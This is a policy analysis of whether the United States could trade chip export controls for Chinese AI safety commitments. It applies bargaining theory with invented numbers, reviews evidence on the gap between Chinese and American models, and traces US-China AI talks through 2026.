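Chips stay useful for years, but the calculation treats each batch as used up within the round. After several rounds, China would have a stock that Washington couldn't take back, and the larger the stock, the less China might need the next batch.

Let v be the value to China of another batch. Restricting its models still costs China 0.4 a round, so it complies if

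(v − 0.4) / (1 − d) ≥ v, or d ≥ 0.4 / v

When v is 1, the threshold is 0.4, as before. If China's stock reduces v to 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.8. If v is 0.4 or lower, no amount of patience is enough, because a batch benefits China no more than the restrictions harm it.

The American gains don't accumulate in the same way. A Chinese lab could withhold a dangerous model for four rounds and publish it in the fifth. American defenders would have had time to prepare, but the United States would lose much of what it had traded chips for, and China would still have all the chips.

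Old chips lose value as better ones appear, so China may want the tenth batch as much as the first. The durability of chips therefore weakens the arrangement but doesn't necessarily end it. The problem is much smaller for compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, because nobody can stockpile it.

### Why patience can delay agreement

The two governments have to agree on the terms of a deal before they can enforce it. Suppose the United States could loosen its controls by any amount, with the costs and benefits rising in proportion. China would accept as little as 40 percent of the original loosening, which would just cover the cost of its own restrictions and leave the United States with a gain of 4.4. The United States would go as high as 150 percent, where it would break even and China would gain 5.5. Both governments prefer anything between those limits to no deal, but China wants more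 loosening and the United States wants less.

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that governments that care more about the future are less likely to cheat on an agreement, because they have more to lose, but have more reason to hold out for good terms, because they will live with them for longer. He suggests that this helps explain the early Cold War arms competition. In the invented example, a d close to 1 makes both countries more likely to keep an agreement but also more stubborn in negotiating one. Delay would be especially harmful here if Chinese labs kept publishing stronger models during the talks.

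### When a concession shifts the balance of power

Some concessions also make the other side stronger in later talks. Fearon's 1995 article gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns cared less about the islands than about the risk that Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War, which both governments had wanted to avoid.

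Chips could have the same effect if more compute gave China more capable AI and so a stronger bargaining position. In the invented example, suppose the chips later let China extract further concessions that leave the United States worse off by 3. The American gain of 2 would become a loss of 1, and Washington would refuse the deal. China would gladly promise not to demand those concessions, since it would still gain 3 from the original deal, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it had the chips.

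This problem doesn't always prevent a deal. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) modelled two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where holding more land improves a state's odds in a war. He found that they never fight as long as the odds change smoothly with the amount of land, because the state making demands can always find one small enough that its rival would rather concede than fight. But the concessions can add up. If extra land improves the odds only a little, the two states settle into a rough balance, but if it improves them a lot, the state that starts out weaker gradually loses nearly everything.

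*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift of power, for instance when one state gains a mountain pass, can cause war even when both sides know everything relevant about each other. To avoid war, the weaker side would have to compensate its rival for the coming shift, but it can't credibly promise to keep doing so once it has become the stronger one. If fighting destroys a share c of what is at stake, and both states care a great deal about the future, war is certain only when the shift raises a state's chance of winning by more than c / (1 − c). If war destroyed 10 percent, the pass would have to raise that chance by more than about 11 percentage points to make war certain.

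The same reasoning applies to chips, but those figures don't, because without a deal Washington would keep its controls rather than fight. Selling chips in small batches is fairly safe if each batch adds only a little to China's abilities. But if AI research began to accelerate sharply once a lab had enough compute, one more batch could matter as much as the mountain pass. Whether it is safe to sell chips gradually therefore depends on the disputed question of recursive self-improvement.

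Repeated rounds would not help if the shift were extreme. Fearon's 1995 article compares two states with two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings restrains neither, because the victim won't be alive to retaliate.

### How threats differ from promises

The United States could also use its controls as a threat, which Stein treats as a separate form of linkage from a mutual exchange. Schelling points out that a government has to carry out a promise if it works and a threat if it doesn't. The United States would therefore have to supply chips if China accepted an offer of them, but wouldn't have to do anything if China gave in to a threat of tighter controls.

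Suppose, in the same invented units, that Washington threatens to tighten its controls unless China restricts its models. Tightening would cost China 3 and the United States 1. China would rather lose 2 by complying than lose 3 by refusing. If the threat works, the United States gains the full 6, compared with 2 from the exchange. If it fails and Washington carries it out, the United States loses 1. With a probability P of failure, the average result is

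6(1 − P) − P = 6 − 7P

This is better than a certain gain of 2 as long as P is below four sevenths, or about 57 percent.

In an exchange, if China would have settled for half as many chips, the United States gives up the other half for nothing. A threat that is larger than necessary does the United States no harm if it works, because it is never carried out. But a larger threat does more harm if it fails, which is why Schelling sees a case for moderate threats. If the United States lost 10 instead of 1 by tightening controls, the threat would be better than the exchange only if its chance of failure was below 25 percent.

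Threats also have a credibility problem. Once China has published a dangerous model, tightening the controls leaves the United States worse off by 1 and doesn't bring the model back, so Beijing may doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. Schelling's remedy is to break a large threat into small ones with clear terms. He notes that a donor that threatens to cut off all foreign aid may not be believed, but one that trims the aid a little after each misuse of funds can prove that it will carry out its threats. Similarly, Washington could threaten to tighten the controls by a modest, specified amount after each dangerous release.

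China gains 3 from the exchange and so has a reason to preserve it, whereas under the threat it loses 2 and has good reason to look for a way out. If China learned to make enough of its own chips that it would lose only 1 from tighter controls, the threat would stop working.

A threat must also come with a promise, because China will comply only if it believes that complying will spare it the punishment. If Washington planned to tighten the controls whatever China did, as McGuire proposes for the near term, China would lose 3 either way and another 2 if it restricted its models, so it would do better to publish them.

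## How much bargaining power do the chip controls give Washington?

In the invented example, the outcome depended on how much China would gain from looser controls and lose from tighter ones. Nobody can observe those amounts directly, but there is evidence on how far Chinese models trail American ones, how much compute China can make or obtain, and how Chinese buyers respond when Washington allows chip sales.

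### How far behind are Chinese models?

In the spring of 2026, McGuire put China's lag at eight months and Mallaby put it at three to six. Two assessments of one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave the same figures. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model in April and found it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the lag at roughly three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

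CAISI treats AI models as students who sit the same exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task depends on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the American model closest in ability to the Chinese one. V4 matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI also converts ability into a score on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

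DeepSeek picked the tests it reported, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. The measured gap between DeepSeek's V4 and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting a software tool in another programming language, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but committing to its tests in advance left it less room to pick ones that favor American models.

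Most measurements since then give a shorter lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. It also found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. Import AI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag of open-weight models in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

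The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
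| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Several of these figures compare release dates, so they measure the lag just after a strong Chinese release, when it is smallest. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next strong release. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes more than two months in which Chinese labs released little of note while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google brought out major new models. Kimi K3.1 Pro ended the lull on 24 October.

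Gaps in test scores are harder to interpret than gaps in months. Stanford University's AI Index, according to The Next Web (2026), put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. These percentages don't convert into months, because the last few points on a test may be the hardest to gain. The choice of unit matters in Epoch AI's data too, where the four-month lag represents about the same difference in ability as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

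Reported scores can conflict even on a single index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points on an index that combines ten tests, which put it fourth in the world. 佘 reports that this score cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. But EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the same model 46 or 47 points on the index and a gap of 11 or 12. Either the two reports use different versions of the index or one of them is wrong.

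Chinese models may lag further behind American ones in the abilities that matter most for a safety agreement than in overall scores. Moonshot's release of an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July upset what Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes as a comfortable assumption in Washington that China was six to 12 months behind. But a week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in carrying out cyberattacks. The testers asked models to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated break-in at a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in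 one of its ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

As of late 2026, Mallaby's estimate of three to six months fits the general scores better than McGuire's eight. Eight months remains plausible for the harder tests and for the periods between Chinese releases. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models that American labs use internally.

China's supply of chips is better evidence of what the controls deny it than how far its labs lag behind the frontier. A lab can stay close to the frontier while badly short of chips if it copies others or uses its chips unusually well. A lab also trains a model once but needs compute every time somebody uses it.

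### How much compute can China make for itself?

McGuire estimates that in 2026 China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, gives figures for 2025 that allow a rough check. US government sources expected Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 200,000 of them that year, while other estimates reached 700,000 or more. Nvidia had already shipped over 3.6 million of its Blackwell chips.

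If Nvidia kept up that pace, it would have shipped about 7 million chips by the end of the year, and Huawei's output would be between 3 and 10 percent of that number. If, for illustration, a Huawei chip does a third of the work of a Blackwell, the computing power of Huawei's output would be about 1 to 3 percent of Nvidia's. McGuire's 2 percent is in the middle of that range, so it looks reasonable, although he was writing about a different year and about American firms in general, not Nvidia alone.

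The high estimate for Huawei also overstates what China could make alone. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei used two Chinese chip design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to obtain the processing part of its chips from TSMC in Taiwan, in breach of the controls. The estimates of 700,000 or more include these parts. Chinese factories also rely on foreign companies to maintain some of their equipment, and Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory chips before Washington extended the controls to them.

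China's domestic chip output is a good measure of how much compute the country would have if it lost every foreign source, and therefore of how strong Washington's bargaining position could become. The current strength of that position depends on how much compute Chinese labs get from abroad.

### How the controls leak

Smuggling is the most obvious way around the controls. Chatham House describes it as reportedly widespread, with traders in third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore allegedly reselling chips to China. The profits are large enough that many people will take the risk. Companies that resell chips may also rent out computing power. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, also sells Chinese companies computing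 power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

Renting chips abroad was legal, so it weakened Washington's bargaining position more openly than smuggling did. A Chinese lab that could rent good American chips in Malaysia had little reason to want Beijing to make concessions for the right to import them.

Distillation needs no forbidden chips, and it reduces what a lab must discover itself. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the allegation. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own design improvements.

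American companies tightened their defences against distillation during 2026. 佘 argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out afterwards, disproves the idea that Chinese progress depends on copying. The model is some evidence against the strongest version of that idea, but its developer, Moonshot, might have collected the answers it needed before the defences improved, or found a way past them.

The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses renting and, to some extent, smuggling, but not distillation. Tang reports that, besides requiring licences, it obliges overseas data centres with customers in China and certain other countries to identify who uses their chips. If it works, Chinese labs will have fewer alternatives to buying American chips, and permission to buy or rent them will become more valuable.

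It's too early to tell whether that is happening. EconoTimes reported at the end of November that Z.ai's next model, expected that month, might not appear until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to 12 or more because of American limits on compute. These are forecasts from a weak source. Existing data centres also have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule can hardly be the whole reason for a delay in November.

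The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that this had never happened with one of the bureau's rules before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attended the summit between Trump and Xi that week, so the Treasury is now involved in both the controls and relations with Beijing, which should make linkage easier to arrange.

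Congress could make the chip controls harder to trade away. The House has passed a bill to extend them to remote access, and some senators want Congress to review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. A president who wants to loosen a control written into law as part of a deal needs Congress to agree. But a restriction that the president can't easily lift is also a more credible threat.

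### Are chips a lasting chokepoint?

Chatham House accepts that the controls limit how much compute Chinese companies have, but denies that chips are a permanent chokepoint, an input so essential that whoever controls it can decide how fast others advance. Besides smuggling, it cites better algorithms and model designs, which let labs do more with each chip. It also argues that countries will increasingly benefit from using small models throughout the economy, which doesn't require the most advanced chips. It compares DeepSeek with Huawei, which produced a 5G phone, the Mate 60 Pro, in 2023 despite American controls.

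Kimi K3 has strengthened this argument. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the model was the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1, and that its developer, Moonshot, was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources". DW, the German broadcaster, reported that K3 matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests with far less computing power.

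McGuire argues that the controls will constrain China more as AI advances, because the compute needed to develop and run a leading model is growing exponentially. A country that makes 2 percent of its rival's computing power can perhaps gather enough for one good model today, but if the next model needs several times as much, ingenuity may no longer make up for the shortage.

Both arguments can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best American lab has five times as much compute as the best Chinese lab. Each year, the American lab's compute quadruples, the Chinese lab's doubles, and better methods triple what either lab can do with a unit of compute. The American lab's effective compute then grows 12-fold a year and the Chinese lab's grows sixfold.

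The Chinese lag in years is the time the American lab needed to grow by the size of the gap. At the start it is

log 5 / log 12 = 0.65 years, or about eight months

The gap in effective compute then doubles every year, and each doubling adds log 2 / log 12 years, or a little over three months, to the lag. The Chinese lab needs log 5 / log 6 years, about 11 months, to reach the American lab's current level. The table compares this with a perfect embargo, under which Chinese compute stops growing.

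| | Chinese compute doubles every year | Chinese compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Lag today | 8 months | 8 months |
| Lag after one year | 11 months | 14 months |
| Lag after two years | 14 months | 21 months |
| Time to reach today's American level | 11 months | 18 months |

In both columns, the lag grows, as McGuire predicts, and the Chinese lab reaches today's American level within a year and a half, as Chatham House would expect. Even the perfect embargo takes about a year and a half to increase the lag to 18 months, the bottom of the range McGuire thinks tighter controls could achieve. Distillation would shorten all these times, and trade secrets that Chinese labs could not learn would lengthen them.

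Washington's leverage from the chip controls depends on what Beijing wants. If Beijing wants to catch up with the best American models, relief from the controls becomes more valuable every year. If it wants good models to use throughout its economy, it can get them somewhat later without American permission, although it would still need many chips to run them.

Tighter controls could also make it harder for Beijing to grant the concession that Washington wants. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, argues in *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site 观察者网, that further pressure would turn China's effort to catch up with closed American models into a contest over the global open-source ecosystem. If Chinese labs came to depend on open-weight releases to win users abroad, Beijing would give up more by restricting those releases.

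Chatham House recommends several layers of control instead of relying on hardware. Governments would limit the compute available for training, check who uses powerful systems through the cloud, and restrict what users can ask those systems to do. The November rule adds some of the cloud checks. Several layers would be harder for a rival to evade than one, so Washington would have more to offer in return for an agreement. But each layer requires allied governments to cooperate, and Chatham House warns in the same article that frequent changes in American policy make it hard for them to plan.

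### What does Beijing want?

Chinese AI companies want more compute, and McGuire reports that they and government leaders have repeatedly named the export controls as the biggest constraint on China's AI development. Many labs would also prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Developers write their code for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips, and Rhodium Group judges CUDA far easier to use than Huawei's younger alternative. A lab that has to keep up with foreign competitors can't easily spend months moving its code to a new system. But Huawei has reportedly been working on software that would let CUDA-based models run on its own chips.

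Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that China wants to develop every layer of AI, from chips to applications. He said its policymakers want to use AI to improve industries and public services, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. Beijing therefore has reason to reserve part of its market for Huawei, even if that slows Chinese labs. When a lab buys an Nvidia chip instead, Huawei loses a customer whose orders and complaints would have helped it improve.

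Beijing has several ways to steer its companies away from foreign chips. In 2024 its planning agency introduced energy-efficiency rules that, according to Rhodium Group, technically bar new installations of Nvidia's H20, whether or not officials enforce them. The internet regulator can restrict foreign equipment on security grounds. In the spring of 2026, Beijing's objections kept approved companies from buying any H200s. In November, Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

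Bessent's explanation was that the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If so, Beijing is giving up useful compute now to become independent later, and offering more H200s would give Washington very little bargaining power.

Other explanations would leave Washington in a stronger position. Chinese labs may have ignored the H200 because they could rent better chips abroad. Chatham House notes that Washington placed a 25 percent tariff on the chip, so the price may also have put them off. Or Beijing may be feigning indifference to get a better offer, as bargaining theory predicts. The November rule is a partial test. If orders for the H200 rise once Chinese labs lose their rented compute, renting was the main reason for the weak demand. If orders stay low, self-reliance is the more likely reason, although Beijing could hold purchases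 back for a while as a negotiating tactic.

American policy has given Beijing reasons to favour Huawei. Rhodium Group distinguishes two approaches to chip sales. President Biden's "freeze-in-place" policy kept a fixed limit on the chips China could buy, so that the gap would widen as American chips improved. Under the "sliding scale" that the Trump administration appeared to favour in 2025, Washington would allow better chips as Huawei's improved, so that Nvidia could keep competing for Chinese customers. But if Washington relaxes its rules when Huawei's chips improve, Beijing can win concessions by supporting Huawei, without promising anything about AI safety.

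Beijing also has to consider whether an American concession would last, given Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025. A Chinese company that builds a data centre around American chips risks not getting the next shipment. Rhodium Group therefore expected Chinese companies to buy H20s while they could and keep investing in Huawei. The same uncertainty would lower the value of any chips offered in a safety deal.

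### Which concessions would be worth more than the H200?

Newer Nvidia chips would be worth more to Chinese labs than the H200, which AsiaOne calls the company's second-tier AI chip. But Beijing could block purchases of newer chips too, for the same reasons it objected to the H200.

Relief on high-bandwidth memory would suit Beijing better. This memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy, so Huawei needs it to build competitive AI chips. Washington added it to the controls in 2024, and China reportedly asked for relief in 2025. If Washington granted it, Huawei could make more chips, and Beijing would not have to choose between more compute and greater independence.

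Chipmaking equipment would be worth the most to a government that wants independence, because it would let China increase production for years, but it is also what Washington is least likely to sell. Rhodium Group distinguishes the controls it calls foundational, which are meant to hold back China's own chip production, from "transactional" ones, which Washington uses for bargaining. The equipment controls are foundational, and Rhodium Group expected the administration to keep them. Controls on chip-design software turned out to be transactional, since Washington imposed them during the 2025 trade dispute and then withdrew them.

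In the earlier example, China's restrictions on open-weight models are worth 6 to the United States and harm China by 2. China would refuse to trade them for more H200s if the chips were worth only 1 to it. Washington would refuse to sell equipment if the sale harmed it by 9, even if China valued the equipment at 8. A deal needs an export that is worth more than 2 to China and harms the United States by less than 6, such as memory that is worth 5 to China and whose sale harms the United States by 4.

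Selling memory to China might well weaken Washington's bargaining position more than that, because every chip Huawei builds with it reduces China's need for American chips, and therefore what Washington can offer or threaten later. Selling the H200 would preserve some Chinese dependence if Chinese companies bought it, but Beijing discourages them from buying it, partly for that reason.

### Rare earths

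China can bargain with its own export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets for electric motors and many other products. It can cut off supplies by refusing export licences.

Rhodium Group describes how China's rare-earth controls became tied to American chip controls in 2025. In early April, China responded to new American tariffs by adding seven rare earths to its list of controlled exports. On 9 April, Washington raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent and told Nvidia it could no longer sell the H20 freely. After the two sides eased the dispute, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips would break American rules. China then restricted licences for rare-earth materials and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world. In July, Washington let H20 sales resume.

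American officials publicly disagreed about whether they had traded chips for magnets. Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later suggested there had been one, and other officials claimed the H20 ban had been a bargaining chip all along. Rhodium Group reads the reversal as a tacit admission that China's pressure had worked. Nvidia's lobbying may also have mattered. Huang met President Trump at the White House four days before the company announced the change.

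If Lutnick was right, Washington has already made a concession on chips in exchange for magnets. That shows linkage can work between these two governments, but Washington can't use the same concession again to get a safety agreement. As long as China can threaten to cut off supplies to American factories, Washington may also use the next loosening of the controls to keep them supplied.

Rare earths also make American threats riskier. In the earlier example, Washington gained 6 if a threat of tighter controls worked and lost 1 if it failed and Washington carried it out. Suppose China would respond to tighter controls by withholding rare earths, which would cost the United States another 4. With a probability P of failure, the average result becomes

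6(1 − P) − 5P = 6 − 11P

The threat is now better than a certain gain of 2 only if P is below about 36 percent, down from 57 percent. China's ability to retaliate also makes failure more likely.

A short dispute favours China. Manufacturers use up magnets as they make products, and a factory that runs out has to stop, whereas a lab that can't buy new chips can keep using the ones it has. Over a longer period, both governments' leverage may decline as Huawei improves its chips and other countries find new sources of rare earths.

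China's leverage could nevertheless help a safety agreement last. The United States would be less tempted to break a promise on chips if China could respond by restricting rare earth exports. Beijing would then have more reason to trust that promise, and might ask for less in exchange for its own.

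## What have American and Chinese talks on AI produced so far?

The two governments have bargained over export controls and made promises to each other about AI, but nothing on the public record shows them trading one for the other. Since 2024 they have agreed on a few modest points about AI while the chip controls stayed in force. In the autumn of 2025, the United States suspended an export rule in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths.

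### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Biden administration sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats, who raised the export controls. Both governments published accounts of the meeting, but Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds no substantive agreement in the public record and describes the day as mostly "setting up the table".

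Beijing complained about the chip export controls at the first meeting, but it did not publicly name anything it would do about AI risk if Washington relaxed them. Washington did not publicly offer to relax them.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States made no concessions on chip export controls in return, and it expanded them the following month. The promise required almost nothing of either government, since neither had said it wanted AI to make that decision and neither agreed to let the other check.

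Then the official talks lapsed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, writing shortly before they resumed, thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without holding any (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

### The Busan exchange, October 2025

In late September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies. This "affiliates rule" stopped a blacklisted Chinese manufacturer from buying American technology through a subsidiary. China answered in October with broad new licensing rules for rare earths. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, each side agreed to pause its new measure.

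The 2025 trade deal between the United States and China did not cover AI safety. In *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed export controls on rare earths, stop retaliating against American chipmakers and halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

The Busan deal shows that both governments are willing to trade export controls. But that deal was easy to arrange because each side gave up a rule that it could reinstate with a signature if the other cheated. Each could also tell fairly quickly whether the other was complying, for example by checking whether magnets were reaching its factories. A trade of chips for restrictions on open-weight models would be much harder to undo.

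Even the easy trade went less smoothly than the White House had announced. Eleven months later, American officials were still pressing for rare-earth shipments to "return to appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the chip controls by agreeing to sales of the H200 to China. This was the largest concession on chips since 2022, and the kind Mallaby would offer as a sweetener for a safety agreement, but the administration announced no Chinese promise about AI in return.

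### Beijing, May 2026

On Trump's visit to Beijing, the first by an American president since 2017, the two leaders agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The White House presented the visit's results, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), as good for American workers, farmers and industry.

Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun. He told reporters on 19 May that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI, but he mentioned no signed document in the remarks published in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The official Chinese account therefore does not support reports by some news aggregators that the two leaders signed an AI safety pact. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials were planning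 the first session for September but had not settled its dates, participants or agenda, which also makes a signed pact seem unlikely.

Chip controls were reportedly not on the Beijing agenda, although people watched for signs of them. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai recall that much of the debate before the summit was about whether Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, would travel with Trump. He was not on the first list of 16 business leaders, but he attended.

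According to another analysis from Fudan University, the Geneva talks were between diplomats and science officials, but by May 2026 trade negotiators on both sides were also coordinating on AI because they met often and had a channel that worked. The analysts therefore expected the dialogue to lean towards trade and to cover export controls as well as the governance of models. This would make linkage easier, since the officials discussing AI risk could also discuss tariffs and licences.

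Chinese specialists expected little from the dialogue. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred narrow projects such as technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Chinese commentators also did not expect the talks to bring relief on chips. In July, according to Asia Times (2026), they predicted that Washington would tighten its controls further and argued that this would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

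### Washington, September 2026

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi began a state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng during trade talks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. In remarks carried by Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), he listed tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the existing trade truce. He did not mention chip controls. They may have come up under the broad heading of "issues of common concern", but nothing in the announced results suggests it. The Fudan analysts were right about who would run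 the talks, but their expectation that export controls would follow has not been publicly confirmed.

Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ slightly. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would next meet "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said it would next meet "in November 2026".

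The incident channel sensibly aims to keep either country from mistaking an AI malfunction for an attack. If an American company's AI agent malfunctioned and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. A prompt message from Washington could explain what had happened and perhaps help the Chinese engineers stop the agent. The Tsinghua scholar had warned of this kind of misreading.

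But the channel works only if a government is willing to report an embarrassing failure quickly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As announced, the arrangement lets each government decide what to report.

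Trump showed little interest in going further. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that during Xi's visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. About a week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls for cooperation with China. He also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. His government did not abandon the dialogue or the incident channel, but his remarks suggest that he did not want an agreement that would bind American labs.

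### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Straits Times reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This comes closer than anything else so far to the first promise Mallaby wants from China, that its government will review powerful models before release. It still falls well short, because exchanging methods would not commit either government to test models for help with bioweapons or to block those that fail.

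Within a week the Commerce Department had announced its restrictions on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When a reporter asked whether that agreement would affect the summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI but said the two sides were still in touch about the meeting (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

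After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This pledge covers far more than the nuclear promise of 2024, but it is also much vaguer. Bessent did not define "major", so a drone that picks its own target or an AI agent that attacks a computer network might fall outside it. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

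The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, does not include the pledge or mention military decisions. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI risks together and keep AI under human control at all times, and Trump proposes closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "superintelligence". Beijing may well agree with Bessent's version, which is consistent with what Xi said, but so far the only public evidence for a specific military commitment comes from the American side.

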